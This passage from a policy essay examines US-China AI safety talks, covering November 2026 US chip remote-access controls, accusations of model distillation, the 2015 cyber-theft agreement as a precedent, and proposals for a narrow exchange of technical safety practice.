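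Access to models is also uneven. American scientists can download and test the open models that Chinese developers publish, but Chinese scientists have no such access to the leading American models. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its strongest models, and in July it was still limiting Mythos 5 to approved American users. A commitment on testing would therefore require Washington to allow access that it now forbids.

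No method can yet reliably detect a better training technique that a company keeps secret, a small training run on scattered chips, or a stolen copy of a model. The two countries would have to leave these out of an agreement or accept that some cheating will succeed.

Harding's objection is strongest against a strict limit on frontier development. Imperfect inspection can still work for less ambitious promises. For example, three independent methods that each had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation would together catch it about 66 per cent of the time. In the invented example, that is enough when G is 10, but not when it is 20.

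### The chip rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries' data centres. On 16 November the department moved to close that gap. The department's aim, as quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to use American chips "to train advanced SI models".

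The new control took effect on 19 November, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, more than 12 million units of processing performance. TechCrunch estimates that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit also applies to chips split between data centres that work together.

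The control can also cover chips already installed abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator needs permission to start renting them to Chinese companies above the limit. A cluster of 750 chips is too small to identify from a satellite, so officials will rely on data centres' records of who owns their customers.

Officials will consider licence applications under the rule case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and the rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts. The table shows the main ways Chinese companies can get American chips.

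| Route | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buying Nvidia's H200 | Possible under licence; Washington has allowed sales since December 2025 |
| Buying Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips | Not yet allowed; Trump has suggested sales in two or three years |
| Renting abroad, above the limit | Suppliers need a licence; existing services have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one |
| Renting abroad, below the limit | Outside the new control on data centres |
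| Obtaining chips through Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Exporters need a licence, with an exception for qualifying American companies |

Washington is thus selling China some powerful chips while making others harder to rent. Domestic politics partly explains the inconsistency. The rule followed the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections and a scandal at Nvidia that strengthened calls for tighter controls.

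Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, also pushed through the US rule curbing China's access to AI chips, according to a Politico report cited in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

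Beijing has so far held back from retaliating against US moves on chips. On 24 November it extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which chipmakers need. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next move on chips went further.

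### The dispute over copying

American officials and companies also accuse Chinese developers of copying American models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers everywhere use the technique, often to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about using it on a competitor's model without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy ordinary customer could also reach. Kyle Chan of Brookings compared finding such traffic to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack" (O'Brien, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, 2026).

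Kratsios repeated the accusation in a White House memo on 23 April, describing "industrial-scale" campaigns by groups based mainly in China. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a bill that would publicly list those responsible and allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). Several American agencies issued a joint warning in September.

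Chinese officials call the accusations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry responded to the September warning by describing distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use and accusing Washington of a double standard. Some copying also goes the other way. The American company behind the coding tool Cursor has acknowledged building a product on an open model from Moonshot, though Moonshot had published that model for others to use.

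A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by NDTV as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, found that distillation had become mainstream in Chinese industry and that Beijing encouraged it. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. The documents are good evidence that the practice is common, but they do not show that each case involved fraud or theft, and Reuters noted that distillation is not illegal.

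The two governments discussed the issue in Chengdu in July. According to an American official, the Chinese side said it was open to acting against cases that amounted to theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments. The governments would first have to agree on what counts as theft.

Copying models matters for safety because a limit on chips or training runs is less effective if a developer can get some of the same abilities from a rival model's answers. A copied model may also lack the original's safeguards. When American companies block suspicious Chinese users to prevent copying, they make it harder for Chinese scientists to test American models.

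### Do export controls help or hurt the talks?

Chinese officials present US controls on AI chips as an attempt to hold their country back, which makes American proposals for safety limits look like another such attempt. Chip controls and AI safety are also hard to separate because the same economic officials handle both. Before the Shenzhen summit, The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the chip dispute might affect the next AI talks.

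Supporters of the chip controls see them as a source of strength. Harding urges Trump to preserve American leverage on technology and reject any deal that sends China more of the most advanced chips. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who also wants tighter controls, sees no reason they should prevent cooperation on safety.

The controls affect Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases, and expects to take 12 or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented overseas data centres and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips.

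But an advantage gives a negotiator leverage only if they are willing to trade it. Harding and McGuire would keep the controls whatever China promised on safety, and Singer also opposes easing them in return for such promises. Under that policy, the controls could preserve an American lead, but Washington could not trade them for a Chinese commitment. Washington could instead threaten new controls if China broke a promise, which would raise L in the invented example. The threat would work only if Beijing believed that keeping the promise would prevent the new controls. Beijing has less reason to believe this after the November rule, which the administration imposed without accusing China of breaking any commitment on AI safety.

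Any leverage may also be temporary. Harding cites analysts who expect China's AI industry to overcome its shortage of computing power in two to three years. American officials would then know less about China's chips, because fewer would come from American companies.

China's behaviour suggests the controls do less harm to the talks than Beijing's statements imply. China kept talking while controls were in force, as it had in 2024. At Shenzhen, on the day the new rule took effect, it reported a pledge of more cooperation on AI. The clearest sign of harm would be a cancelled meeting, and nobody has publicly linked the lack of news about the November session to chips. But the controls probably make China less willing to accept limits on development.

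### The promise of 2015

The closest test of whether such promises hold is a 2015 agreement on cyber theft. For years American officials had accused Chinese hackers of stealing business secrets. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers, and in August 2015 the press reported that Obama was preparing sanctions. On 25 September 2015, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two presidents promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage, but they did not ban spying for other purposes.

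In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that break-ins by groups it believed to be based in China had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and FireEye also linked it to changes in China's armed forces, public exposure of hackers and pressure from Washington. FireEye had still seen 13 such groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan since the agreement.

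By 2018 American officials believed China was violating the agreement. In November, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well beyond its bounds. The next month, the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with hacking companies in at least a dozen countries and accused them of working with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations. Neither man has stood trial, and most of the other evidence comes from American officials and security companies.

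The promise seems to have added to a decline that had already begun, and then weakened within about three years. Some of the apparent decline may not have been real, because hackers became more careful and harder to identify.

The 2015 case suggests that a political promise can matter when backed by a credible threat. Obama's threat of sanctions gave Xi a reason to make the promise. When relations deteriorated in 2017 and 2018, Washington was already imposing tariffs for other reasons, so China had less to lose by breaking the promise. Whether a hack broke the promise also depended on its motive, which is hard to prove. A hacker who steals an aircraft design may be helping the air force, a manufacturer or both. An agreement against "illegitimate" distillation would have the same weakness.

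AI inspectors would also have less evidence than investigators of hacking. Companies can find traces of hackers in their own networks, as FireEye's clients did, but a secret training run leaves no such traces on computers in other countries.

Each country distrusts the other. In July, Politico reported that China was hesitating over Boeing aircraft because it feared depending on support that the United States could later restrict. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, said after the Shenzhen summit that China had learned to fulfil its promises step by step. This approach could suit an AI agreement, because neither side would lose much if the other stopped early. But it also gives each side a reason to wait for the other to go first.

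### Is it worth talking at all?

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, told Semafor that he was not sure China was "a trustworthy partner" and thought a dialogue would probably involve intellectual property theft. American experts could also give away knowledge, since describing a test in detail can reveal what it misses.

Other critics think China uses meetings to gain time. Kuo Yu-jen of National Sun Yat-sen University in Taiwan said in November that the year's summits had served Xi's aim of dragging things out and continuing to talk. He was speaking of relations in general, but the argument applies to AI if Washington delays restrictions to protect the dialogue. The chip rule is evidence against such delays, since the administration issued it three days before Trump met Xi.

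Supporters say talks need mutual interest, not trust. Senator James Lankford, a Republican from Oklahoma, wants the two countries to discuss limits on AI because it threatens both. Andy Kim, a Democratic senator from New Jersey and former diplomat, is open to a dialogue but wants to see the details. Singer thinks both sides now take extreme risks seriously. He cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who said the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for such risks had produced results similar to Anthropic's.

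According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials also argue that the talks would give Washington insight into Chinese advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a fair reply to the idea that only China would learn from the talks, as long as both sides contribute. But Chinese officials can read this argument too, and may say less if they think the Americans have come to gather intelligence.

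The case for talks is stronger than the case against them if the agenda is narrow. Chinese developers can already study American companies' published safety reports, so a careful discussion of methods would reveal little more. The critics' objections are stronger when they concern detailed tests, unreleased models or any arrangement that requires Washington to delay its own protective measures.

### A narrow exchange of technical practice

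MacCarthy and Schonander propose a dialogue in which neither government negotiates. Experts would meet regularly to compare how they assess and reduce a few risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and model errors that could cause a catastrophe in critical infrastructure. They could discuss how to test a model before release, make it follow its users' intentions and keep it inside a safe environment.

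The idea of "parallel" action comes from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each country would adopt a safety measure because it considers the measure useful, whether or not the other does the same. Neither would need to verify the other's compliance, because neither would be relying on the other's promise for its own safety.

The talks MacCarthy and Schonander propose would exclude export controls, China's access to American models and any pressure on China to abandon open models, though experts could still discuss how to make open models more secure. The consultant Paul Triolo goes further, suggesting that the two governments define red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander would put off red lines until the two sides had built up some trust.

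The proposal avoids most of the obstacles, mainly because it requires so little. It would not stop either country from racing, and a developer could ignore whatever the experts learned. Its main value for a later agreement is that if American and Chinese scientists can run the same test and get the same result, their governments will at least have something they could verify.

Singer would limit what the experts share. They could discuss how to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave, but not the specialist biological knowledge that developers put into their models or the prompts that extract sensitive information. He wants American officials to set these limits with the companies that build the models, while remembering that the companies have their own interests.
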